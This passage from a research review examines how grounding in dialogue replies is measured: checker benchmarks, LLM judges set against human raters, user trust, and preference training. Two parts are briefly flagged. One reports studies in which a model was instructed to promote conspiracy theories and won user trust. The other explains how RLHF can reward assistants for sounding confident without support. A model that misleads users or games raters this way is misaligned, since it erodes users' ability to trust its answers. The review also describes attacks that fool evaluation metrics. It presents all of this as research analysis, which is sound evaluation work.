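The critic was mostly right to classify GODEL's replies as grounded, because they contained little beyond the source. Its treatment of the human answers is harder to defend, because it seems to have penalized them for being less similar to the source than GODEL's replies were (a BERTScore of 69.9 against 81.7). Different wording may not be the only reason, since Ghaddar and colleagues say their answers paraphrase the source less than FaithDial's. The answers also respond to the user's situation, for example by suggesting that the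 sister move to Germany, but the critic's input doesn't include the conversation that makes this sensible.

In a separate test on ordinary FaithDial examples, the researchers removed the conversation, including the user's question, from GODEL's input. The share of replies that the critic flagged fell from 0.3% to zero, so by this measure the model did better without the conversation.

Metrics that do read the conversation have a different weakness. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested whether bad replies could score as high as human ones or higher. They used 100 everyday conversations without sources from DailyDialog and 60 conversations with sources from Topical-Chat. Their bad replies included fixed phrases such as "Hello", scrambled sentences, and text repeated from the conversation.

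One of the metrics was UniEval, a T5-based model that scores a reply by answering yes-or-no questions about it. In one DailyDialog conversation, a speaker asks "What did you want to drink?" and the human reply is about getting a soda. In the repeated-text attack, the reply is that question, either alone or followed by the human reply. Such text scored at least as high as the human reply 76% of the time on DailyDialog but 4% of the time on Topical-Chat, perhaps because UniEval had been trained on other Topical-Chat conversations. Fixed phrases matched or beat the human reply 6% of the time on DailyDialog and almost never on Topical-Chat.

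Vasselli and colleagues ran the same attacks on prompted language models. Attacks using repeated text succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 48% of the DailyDialog cases but against GPT-4o in only 6%, so using a stronger model largely removed this weakness. These results concern general quality, not grounding.

### Current checking models

By 2025, many developers were using models built to decide whether a document supports a claim. These models are usually tested on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labeled datasets. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims that a model accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores about 50%.

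Two of the datasets involve dialogue, but they contain summaries of interviews and meetings rather than replies to a user. They therefore test whether a checker can compare a summary with the conversation it came from, but not whether it can interpret a reply such as "25 years old", which makes sense only after a question.

The scores for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, come from *HalluGuard* (2025). The others come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a company's account of its own checker, which combines the verdicts of three models.

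| Checker | Parameters | Interview summaries | Meeting summaries | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 72.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 73.3 | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 75.3 | 81.1 | 79.0 |
| GauntletScore | three models | 74.7 | 80.4 | 79.5 |

A specialized model with 9 billion parameters now matches the average score of a general model more than three times its size, but the two dialogue datasets show little sign of progress. Each has fewer than 800 claims, so the margin of error on a single score is about 3 points or more, and most of the differences in those two columns are smaller than that.

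Some vendors report larger gains over older methods. *Deepchecks* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for its own checker on 1,100 examples from TRUE, compared with 0.65 for the RAGAS faithfulness score with GPT-4o. It doesn't report results for dialogue separately.

Long sources may still be a problem. AggreFact-CNN pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and the six single models with the highest averages score only 63.9 to 67.8 on it. Hobbs and Hinson report 76.5 for their combined system, which breaks each claim into parts and checks them separately. Some of the apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes, since Zhang and colleagues found errors in AggreFact-CNN's human labels.

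Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson ran two of their three models individually on the full benchmark of 29,320 claims. Each passed about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones.

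## How close do language-model judges come to human raters?

Language-model judges come fairly close to human raters on grounding, which is whether a source supports a reply. They do much worse on whether a reply is plausible and on which of two replies is better. Even the grounding results are weaker than they look, because most of the replies in the tests were grounded, and a judge can agree with people about those without being able to identify the ungrounded ones.

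### Long conversations with passages

The most useful dialogue evidence comes from MTRAG. Katsis and colleagues had annotators create 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, by questioning a live system and correcting its answers. They chose 20 of these conversations, with 159 user turns, for human evaluation. At each turn, three annotators saw the conversation so far, the relevant passages and three replies in random order. The replies were GPT-4o's, Llama 3.1 405B's and the human-corrected reference answer. The annotators scored each reply from 1 to 4 for faithfulness (meaning grounding), appropriateness, naturalness and completeness, and compared the replies in pairs.

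Katsis and colleagues single out two metrics that correlate well with the annotators' grounding scores. RAGAS faithfulness uses a language model to check a reply claim by claim, and Bert-K-Precision is BERTScore precision against the passages. The table gives rank correlations for the two models' replies to questions that the passages answer at least in part.

| Human rating | The two grounding metrics | Scores that use a human answer |
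|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.68–0.69 | 0.27–0.53 |
| Appropriateness | 0.28–0.32 | 0.45–0.49 |
| Naturalness | 0.34–0.36 | 0.11–0.42 |
| Completeness | 0.59–0.63 | 0.33–0.49 |

RAGAS uses a language model but has no clear advantage here over Bert-K-Precision, which only compares word vectors and comes within 0.04 of RAGAS on every rating. Neither metric tracks appropriateness well, which makes sense because both mainly compare the reply with the passages.

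The last column includes scores from the four-model judge described earlier. Although this judge has the most information, its correlation with the grounding ratings is at most 0.53, probably because its single score also covers appropriateness and completeness.

No metric predicted the annotators' choices between replies well. RAGAS faithfulness had a correlation of 0.01 with win rate, which measures how often annotators preferred a reply. It did much better on averages, scoring the human answers 0.86, GPT-4o 0.80 and Llama 0.78, the same order as their win rates of 59.3%, 47.8% and 47.4%. The annotators may still have considered grounding when choosing. Both models averaged 3.5 out of 4 for it, so in many pairs both replies were probably well supported and the choice depended on something else.

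The four-model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with win rate, but that figure may be too high. The judge scores each answer by comparing it with the human answer, so a human answer is compared with itself, and annotators liked the human answers best. Katsis and colleagues left the human answers out of the table's correlations for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for win rate. They also tried a judge adapted from MT-Bench, a popular test of chat assistants, and gave it the conversation and passages but no human answer. Its scores had a correlation of −0.17 with win rate, and they found that it favored machine-written text.

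The annotators agreed on grounding for 89.6% of replies, but the definition of agreement was generous. A reply counted if all three gave the same score, or if two did and the third was one point away. If three annotators scored at random, each with a 70% chance of giving a 4, a 20% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 2, they would average 3.6, about the same as in this study, and "agree" on 75% of replies. The real annotators did better than that, but 89.6% is not as close to perfect agreement as it sounds.

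### Questions that the passages can't answer

The correlations above leave out the questions on which models are most likely to make things up. Only seven of the 159 turns in the human evaluation fell outside the answerable and partly answerable group. Katsis and colleagues separately analyzed automatic scores for 55 such questions. The models received no passages for these questions and were told to say so when the documents contained no answer.

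| Replies from | Admitted not knowing | RAGAS faithfulness | Four-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Most of the human answers correctly admitted not knowing, unlike most of the models' replies, but RAGAS gave both about the same score. The four-model judge scored the human answers higher but still gave the models' replies about two thirds of the maximum. Many of these replies must have been ungrounded, because with no passages, only the earlier conversation could have supported an answer.

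Katsis and colleagues correct such scores with a separate "I don't know" detector, which matched human labels more than 97% of the time. They measured this on the same 159 turns, where "I don't know" was rarely the right reply, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Plausibility without a source

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tests judges on dialogue with no source document, so its results concern plausibility and not grounding. For its dataset, UPHELD, professional writers composed about 800 conversations on everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. Models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then wrote alternative next turns. Five annotators compared each model turn with the human reply for content and style, and decided whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation.

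"Reasonable" is somewhat stricter than "plausible", because the instructions let annotators fail a reply for being too wordy or adding nothing helpful. The next table shows how well automatic scores correlated with these ratings on UPHELD and two other collections, one from people's conversations with chatbots (LLM Arena) and the other from Topical-Chat.

| Score | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
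|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges, four prompts | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Combined judge (random forest) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The combined judge is a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees. Subasic and colleagues trained it on UPHELD to predict the human ratings from the judges' scores and a set of word-overlap and similarity scores. It did far better than any single judge on held-out UPHELD replies, but almost all of the gain disappeared on the other two collections. One possible reason is that the forest learned to recognize the randomly chosen replies that UPHELD includes as a check on the annotators. That would not help on the other collections, where the new replies all came from GPT-4o.

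The test was unfair to the single judges because most of their prompts had them check whether the new reply matched the human one, while annotators had to ignore the human reply when they rated reasonableness. But when Subasic and colleagues gave a judge the annotators' own instructions, its correlation was still only 0.08.

They attribute the weak results partly to lopsided ratings, since every model except the random baseline scored well above 80% for reasonableness, but that can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unreasonable, and a mediocre judge flags 50 of them along with 90 of the 900 reasonable ones. Its correlation with the human labels would be 0.35, well above that of any single judge tested. If half the replies were unreasonable and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the correlation would rise only to 0.44.

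Judges also did better on replies that people agreed on. The average κ between annotators was 0.33, and all five gave the same score to only about a quarter of the items. Subasic and colleagues treated each item's most common score as correct and measured how often judges matched it. They don't specify which of the three ratings the figures cover.

| Annotators who gave the winning score | Match by annotators | Match by judge, scale of 1 to 5 | Match by judge, yes or no |
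|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The yes-or-no judge's higher figures in the first two rows don't show that it is better than the annotators, because it chose between only two answers and a guess would be right about half the time. The annotators' figures are also too high, because each annotator's own vote helped to pick the winning score. It is more useful to compare the rows. Both judges matched people most often on items that people found easy. Researchers who drop items on which raters disagree, as Dziri and colleagues did with some replies in BEGIN, therefore make judges look better than they would be in use.

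### A judge against a second person

A judge's agreement with a human rater is easier to interpret when compared with a second human's agreement with that same rater. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) makes this comparison on 50 answers to single questions, not on dialogue. Two experts scored how fully the retrieved text supported each answer, from 0 to 1, without seeing each other's scores. RAGAS, using GPT-5.1 as its language model, scored the same answers.

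| Measure | The two experts | RAGAS and expert 1 | RAGAS and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Scores within 0.1 | 80% | 54% | not given |
| κ with a cutoff of 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | not given |

On the finer measures, the experts agreed with each other clearly more than either agreed with RAGAS. RAGAS does as well as a second expert in the last row, but that near-perfect κ depends on about eight bad answers. With 50 answers, a κ of 0.92 or 0.93 is possible only if the two raters disagreed about a single answer. The published values imply that the first expert scored eight answers below 0.5 and RAGAS scored seven that low. The cutoff is also lenient, because an answer passes even if the text supports only 60% of it.

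Levy and colleagues accept that 50 answers are too few to show whether RAGAS can rank the 122 system configurations they used it to compare. They also checked GPT-5.1's scores against those of other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 220 examples with the same instructions. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. These examples were different from the experts' 50, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable, but a system's exact score depends on which model judges it.

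Validation on short answers may not carry over to long ones. When Levy and colleagues asked for one short sentence, the average RAGAS score on 50 questions was 0.82. When they asked for detail, the answers were about six times as long and the average fell to 0.64. They attribute the drop to longer answers having more claims that can fail, but a RAGAS score is the share of claims that pass, so more claims alone wouldn't lower it. The extra claims must have failed more often. Either the model added unsupported material or the judge was worse at checking it, but no person rated these answers, so it's unclear which.

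### A score that a constant answer would match

*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue assistant that explains the predictions of another machine-learning model. The assistant calls a software tool, such as one that lists the factors behind a prediction, and puts the output into words. Human raters and a small Llama 3.1 model judged whether the replies in 71 question-and-answer pairs matched the tool's output, and the model's judgments agreed with the human ones about 90% of the time.

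People rated 93.6% of the replies about sentiment analysis and 91.5% of those about heart rate as faithful. A program that passed every reply would therefore have agreed with people at least as often as the judge did, without detecting any errors. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless call the judge's agreement with people promising. Their check on whether replies made coherent use of the earlier conversation has the same problem. The judge agreed with people in just over 80% of cases, while people rated 90.9% and 94.7% of the replies in the two subjects as coherent.

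The set contained only about five unfaithful replies, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of them the judge caught. Even a perfect result would have proved little, because a judge that catches only 55% of unfaithful replies has a 5% chance of catching five out of five.

### A judge stricter than the annotators

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) studied 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made when it answered questions and cited YouTube videos as evidence. Three language models judged whether each video's transcript, title, description and upload date supported the claim. Two annotators then checked about 100 claims each. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello avoided the shortage of bad examples by choosing both samples so that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged roughly half of the claims.

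| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 | Unsupported claims missed (of 46, annotator 2) | False alarms (of 55, annotator 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 7 | 3 |

The annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled, which is roughly how often the judges agreed with each annotator. The judges' agreement is much better evidence than the 90% in *SIMXAI*, because a program that passed every claim would agree with annotator 2 only 54% of the time.

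Yet the judges differed widely on the audit's main question, with the share of unsupported claims ranging from 3.7% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 was the strictest and flagged 12 claims that annotator 1 had accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think it applied the rule against overstated claims to borderline cases that the annotator let pass. Grok tended to be lenient and accepted 14 claims that annotator 1 had rejected.

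GPT-5.2 was not necessarily wrong about those 12 claims. Human raters can be too lenient, for example by passing a long text because most of it is sound. If the human labels contain such mistakes, a careful judge will score worse against them than a careless one. GPT-5.2 could also have been too literal. To find out, someone would have to reread the 12 claims without knowing who had flagged them.

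Gemini 3 Flash missed no unsupported claims in the sample, but this result also calls for caution because the sample contained far more flagged claims than a random one would. The result depends on about 50 claims that Gemini had passed, and finding no errors among 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. If Gemini flagged 5% of all claims and 6% of those it passed were unsupported, it would miss more unsupported claims than it caught.

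### Before a judge replaces the raters

How much evidence is needed to trust a judge depends on its use. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant can use a judge that is too strict, as long as it is equally strict with both. The developer should check this on replies from both versions, because a judge that penalizes long answers or favors machine-written text may be stricter with one.

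It is harder to estimate what share of an assistant's replies are ungrounded. Let q be the share of replies that the judge flags, d the share of ungrounded replies that it flags, and f the share of grounded replies that it flags by mistake. The true share of ungrounded replies is then

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of replies, d is 90% and f is 8%. Then p is 4.9%, less than half the share the judge flagged. If f were 10%, p would be only 2.5%, and if f were 6%, p would be 7.1%. When ungrounded replies are rare, a small error in f changes p a lot. Measuring an f of 8% to within two percentage points takes about 700 replies that people have labeled grounded, more than any of the grounding studies above had.

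Catching individual bad replies requires a good estimate of d, which requires enough ungrounded replies. A random sample of 100 replies from a good assistant might contain five ungrounded ones. Adding replies that the judge flagged supplies more, but doesn't show which ungrounded replies it misses, so people also have to read a large random sample of the replies it passed, preferably including replies to questions that the source can't answer.

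With five raters, a fair test measures how often the judge and the fifth rater each agree with the majority of the other four. If the judge agrees as often as the fifth rater does, and makes no more mistakes on the ungrounded replies, it can reasonably stand in for one rater. The human labels also need checking, because people and judges can overlook the same unsupported detail. An expert should reread the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the judge, along with some replies that the judge and all the raters passed.

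These tests validate a judge only for the kind of replies in the sample. The combined judge in UPHELD lost most of its accuracy on conversations from other sources, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 often scored the same answers differently. A developer who changes the judge's model, or moves from one-sentence answers to long ones, needs new human labels.

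## Do users prefer and trust the faithful response?

Users tend to prefer faithful replies, but they also like replies that are long, fluent and confident. When these preferences conflict, users can end up choosing an unsupported reply because its problems are harder to notice than its style. Most of the evidence comes from paid rating tasks, which measure what people choose or say they trust, not how they later use an answer.

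### Choosing with the passage in view

Chiesurin and colleagues showed crowd workers a conversation, the passage containing the answer, and two replies, and asked which reply was better. Workers could also mark both replies as good or both as bad. One reply always came from the trained model, and the other from GPT-3 with retrieved passages, GPT-3 alone or a person. Five workers judged each of the 250 items in a comparison, giving 1,250 judgments per comparison.

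| Trained model compared with | Chose the trained model | Chose the other | Chose both | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with passages | 417 | 883 | 203 | 153 |
| GPT-3 alone | 539 | 559 | 21 | 173 |
| People | 578 | 931 | 368 | 109 |

The first two columns include the workers who chose both. The "both" column is calculated from the other counts.

Workers chose GPT-3 with passages 70% of the time and the trained model 33% of the time. Experts had earlier rated 48% of the chosen GPT-3 replies unfaithful. Chiesurin and colleagues conclude that workers preferred unfaithful replies to faithful ones even when they could see the passage. They suspect the reason is lexical alignment, since GPT-3 with passages repeats 37% of the question's words on average and the trained model only 9%.

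Wording doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. GPT-3 without retrieval repeats 38% of the question's words and also writes long replies, yet it only tied with the trained model. The biggest known difference between the two versions of GPT-3 is in content, since retrieval nearly doubled the share of faithful replies. Human replies also beat the trained model's, although they are nearly as short and repeat almost as little of the question.

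But faithfulness isn't the whole explanation either. Replies from GPT-3 with passages beat the trained model's replies about as easily as human-written replies did, although the human-written ones were faithful far more often.

The workers' comments give some idea of their reasons. Workers who preferred the trained model mentioned the document in 76 of 359 comments, compared with 27 of 558 for those who preferred a version of GPT-3. Some difference is expected, because workers would naturally cite the document's support only when a reply had it. About 45% of the chosen GPT-3 replies were faithful, compared with 84% of the trained model's. If only workers who chose faithful replies could have given that reason, there is still a large gap between the 11% or so who did for GPT-3 and the 25% who did for the trained model.

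Comments were optional, and a worker may read a passage without mentioning it. The instructions may also have discouraged checking by describing the document as one "to back up the claims made in the answers", which a worker could take to mean that it supported both replies. The pay was 29 cents per item.

### Checking against the base rates

The figure of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how many unfaithful replies the workers saw. Someone who picked replies from GPT-3 with passages at random would pick an unfaithful one about 60% of the time. For all four sources, the chosen replies were more often faithful than the source's replies in general:

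| Replies from | Faithful among all 500 rated | Faithful among those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 57.8% | 84–95%, depending on the comparison |
| GPT-3 with passages | 39.6% | 52% |
| GPT-3 alone | 22.0% | 33% |
| People | 93.0% | 94% |

So within each system, workers may well have favored the faithful replies. The difficulty is that the 250 items may not have been typical of the 500. Chiesurin and colleagues say only that they sampled "faithful and unfaithful instances", and they may have deliberately balanced the two. The result for GPT-3 with passages depends heavily on the mix:

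| Faithful GPT-3 replies among the 250 | Faithful replies chosen | Unfaithful replies chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (the typical share) | 93% | 56% |
| 125 (half) | 73% | 68% |
| 150 | 61% | 85% |

The published counts don't show whether workers favored faithful or unfaithful GPT-3 replies, because the sample could have contained anywhere from 92 to 165 faithful ones. Workers favored faithful replies if there were fewer than about 130 of them, and unfaithful replies if there were more.

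The trained model's result depends much less on the share of faithful replies in the sample. In the comparison with GPT-3 with passages, 85% of the trained model's chosen replies were faithful, so workers favored its faithful replies unless more than 85% of its replies in the sample were faithful. If the sample was typical, workers chose 49% of the trained model's faithful replies and 12% of its unfaithful ones.

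On the same assumption, GPT-3's unfaithful replies were chosen slightly more often (56%) than the trained model's faithful ones (49%). That fits Chiesurin and colleagues' worry about style, but it doesn't show that workers chose unfaithful replies over faithful ones, because both replies in a pair could be unfaithful. The two systems used the same retriever, so they would often have failed on the same questions. In a typical sample, about 105 of the trained model's 250 replies would be unfaithful. If GPT-3 also failed on all of those questions, the resulting pairs would account for about 525 judgments, and all 424 choices of an unfaithful GPT-3 reply could have come from them. The overlap was surely smaller than that, but only a count of choices in pairs with exactly one faithful reply could settle the question.

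Choosing an unfaithful reply isn't always a mistake, since some of GPT-3's unsupported details may have been true, such as "Madrid, home of the Prado museum".

### Trust and wording

In a second experiment, Chiesurin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by editing faithful replies into pairs that differed in one feature, with 15 pairs for each feature. Workers saw the conversation but no passage, and picked the reply they found more trustworthy. The instructions said that all the answers were correct. Each pair received 20 choices, for a total of 300 per feature.

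| Feature | Trusted more | Trusted less | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question's words | high repetition, 58% | low repetition, 32% | 10% |
| Pronouns | without, 49% | with, 31% | 19% |
| Sentence form | full sentence, 66% | fragment, 26% | 7% |

Using full sentences instead of fragments had the largest effect, larger than that of lexical alignment. The two features often occur together, since turning "Madrid" into a sentence usually means repeating part of the question. Both also help with conversational grounding, because a fragment or a pronoun leaves the user to work out which question the system answered.

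These results are less certain than 300 choices would suggest. The 20 choices about a pair all concern the same two sentences, and only 38 workers took part in the whole study, so the choices aren't independent. For pronouns, a majority of workers agreed on an answer for only about half of the 15 pairs, compared with at least 80% of pairs for the other two features.

A bigger limitation is that every reply was correct and the workers knew it. The experiment shows that wording affects which correct replies people call more trustworthy, but not whether the same wording would make them believe a false one.

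### Confident and fluent errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples themselves for comparison.

The crowd workers missed factual errors and "inconsistency" errors, where the output misrepresents information in the request, and they missed more of both when the text sounded authoritative. For a summary, inconsistency is much the same as a lack of grounding. Compared with ordinary text, the workers reported more factual errors in cautious text, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew the hypothesis, so their annotations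 aren't a perfect standard, but the result is a direct sign that tone affects whether people notice an error.

In another part of the study, one group of workers marked errors in 900 outputs and a different group rated overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. People may not care much about such errors, or they may have overlooked them. The error labels also came from crowd workers, who agreed less on factual errors than on any other kind, and noisy labels make an error's effect on quality look smaller than it is.

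*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page from Radboud University, summarizes a 2026 experiment in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct information. The university attributes this to fluent language making up for the errors. Users could also have given equal ratings because they noticed neither the fluency nor the errors. Distinguishing these explanations would require ratings of an eloquent, correct system and a curt, incorrect one as well. Under either explanation, these ratings would give a developer no reason to choose the correct system.

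Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual assumption that a machine lacks human intuition. Tools for checking the answers made users more skeptical.

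In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Whether they checked the answers depended on the person, and some always did while others never did. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

Users can also give higher ratings to a model that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against. The study concerns truth rather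 than support from a source, and the two conversations differed in more than accuracy. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

### Citations and confidence labels

An obvious remedy is to show users the evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions, saw replies from two anonymous models with web search, and picked the better reply. This makes the votes closer to ordinary use than most of the evidence above.

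They analyzed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. With extra terms for features of the replies, it can be written as

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + β × (feature of A − feature of B),

where the feature might be length or number of citations, on a normalized scale. A positive β means that people tended to pick the reply with more of that feature, after allowing for which models wrote the two replies.

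Longer replies (β = 0.33) and replies with more citations (β = 0.21) were more likely to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations (β = 0.27) were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (β = 0.29). If two replies were otherwise even, one unit more of either would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

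Miroyan and colleagues infer that users may respond to the presence of citations regardless of what the cited pages contain. They stress that the analysis is correlational. A reply with many claims has more citations of every kind, so users could prefer it for the extra information. The "irrelevant" label also covers a range of cases, from pages on a loosely related topic to claims that go slightly beyond the page's content.

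The same study has some evidence that content matters too. The researchers ran one model with and without web search on a general chat site and hid the citations. Users had no clear preference overall, but they preferred the version with search for factual questions. Since they couldn't see the citations, they must have liked something in the text, perhaps its more precise names and dates.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was either right or wrong and came with source icons, a confidence label, a confidence percentage, some other indicator or no indicator. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a calculation of acceleration as force times mass.

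People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, "high" instead of "low" raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did, although the researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was correct. The type of indicator made little difference.

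The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. In the whole sample, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94, and the type of indicator no longer mattered.

People care a great deal about accuracy once they know whether a reply is accurate, which may be why their survey answers seem to conflict with their choices. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 299 American users, who endorsed three rules for how a chatbot should handle conflicting information and said they would trust and use it less if it broke them. They could mean this and still pick a reply that breaks the rules, because nothing in the reply shows that it does.

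The indicators in Warren and colleagues' experiment were unlikely to help people notice errors, because participants couldn't click the source icons in a screenshot and didn't have to act on the answer. In separate interviews, people asked for extracts from the source next to each claim, because following links takes effort. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", which suggests how a citation could lead people to trust an answer without opening the source.

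Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy, describes a review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey that separates three things researchers often treat as one: skepticism about an answer, verification of it and reliance on it in a decision. Someone may give a chatbot a high trust rating and still check a dose with a pharmacist, which most of the studies above would not detect.

### Training and ranking on preferences

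Developers use choices like these to train assistants as well as to compare them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will pick. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies highly, and the assistant learns to produce whatever qualities sway the raters.

A simple model shows how often raters would have to notice unsupported claims for this to work. Suppose one reply is well worded but unsupported, and the other is supported but curt. Let c be the chance that a rater notices the problem and rejects the first reply. Let s be the chance that a rater who doesn't notice picks it for its wording. The unsupported reply then wins with probability

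(1 − c) × s,

which is more than half whenever c is below 1 − 1/(2s). In Chiesurin and colleagues' trust experiment, full sentences beat fragments 72% of the time if one leaves out the undecided. With an s of 0.72, raters would have to catch the problem in at least 31% of such pairs for the supported reply to win more often. If they caught it in 20%, the unsupported reply would win 58% of the time. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because raters would go on missing the same errors.

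Developers can often improve a response's wording without weakening its support in the source, so they don't have to choose between the two. The risk of having to choose is greatest when a confident answer must differ from an honest one, such as when the source doesn't contain the answer.

Evidence on how much RLHF has changed assistants in this way is weak. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated it. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's models at the same level of rated quality. Cohere used preference scores differently, but the models also differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

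Rankings based on votes have the same weakness. Miroyan and colleagues added terms for length and citations to a Bradley–Terry model, which can remove some of the advantage of style. This can also remove credit that a reply deserves, since a longer reply sometimes wins because it is more useful. The adjustment also adds no information about support, so it can't separate two replies with the same length and number of citations when only one reply's citations are relevant.

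A better approach is to have raters check support before they choose, as the GopherCite raters did. Alternatively, a trained checker could assess support first and show raters the result. Warren and colleagues found a large shift after people learned which answers were right. This suggests that checking support first could change raters' choices a good deal, although participants in that experiment did not choose between two replies.

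Even informed preferences can't replace a separate measure of grounding. When both replies are well supported, people choose between them for other reasons, as the MTRAG annotators probably did. A developer can't tell from the win rate alone whether raters found both replies well supported or never checked the support.

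## How do developers, regulators and courts classify ungrounded answers?

Developers, regulators and courts have no shared category for ungrounded answers. Anthropic treats hallucination as an honesty issue, OpenAI gives it its own chapter, and Google has listed grounding tests among its capability benchmarks. The best-known legal ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer depended on whether the company had been careful and whether the customer could reasonably rely on the answer, rather than on whether the answer was grounded.

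### LaMDA's separate scores

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) scores a family of early Google dialogue models, with up to 137 billion parameters, separately on quality, safety and groundedness. Quality is the average of the ratings for sensibleness (which is close to plausibility), specificity and interestingness. The paper adds a safety score because a reply can do well on all three quality ratings and still be harmful.

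| Score | What it measures | Replies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | The reply makes sense in context and contradicts nothing said earlier | all |
| Safety | The reply breaks none of a list of objectives, which aim to avoid risks of harm and unfair bias | all |
| Groundedness | Authoritative outside sources can support the reply's claims about the world | those that make such claims |
| Informativeness | The same as groundedness | all |
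| Citation accuracy | The reply gives the web addresses of its sources | those with explicit claims, except well-known facts |

Groundedness and informativeness both count replies whose claims about the world are supported by sources, but groundedness divides that count by the number of replies that make such claims, while informativeness divides it by the number of all replies. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, 60 of them make claims about the world, and sources support 45 of those. Groundedness is then 75% and informativeness is 45%. A model that nearly always replied "That's a great idea" could get a perfect groundedness score from a few easy claims, but its informativeness would be close to zero.

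Three crowd workers judged the groundedness of each of 784 replies, and the majority decided. They first marked whether the reply made any factual claims, then whether they could verify those claims by checking a known source. Any authoritative source counted, so "Madrid, home of the Prado museum" would pass easily, and the test is closer to factuality than to grounding in a particular document.

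Thoppilan and colleagues exempted personal remarks such as "I baked three cakes last week", because the model may be playing a character. Under Dziri and colleagues' strict rule, described earlier, the same remark would count as a hallucination.

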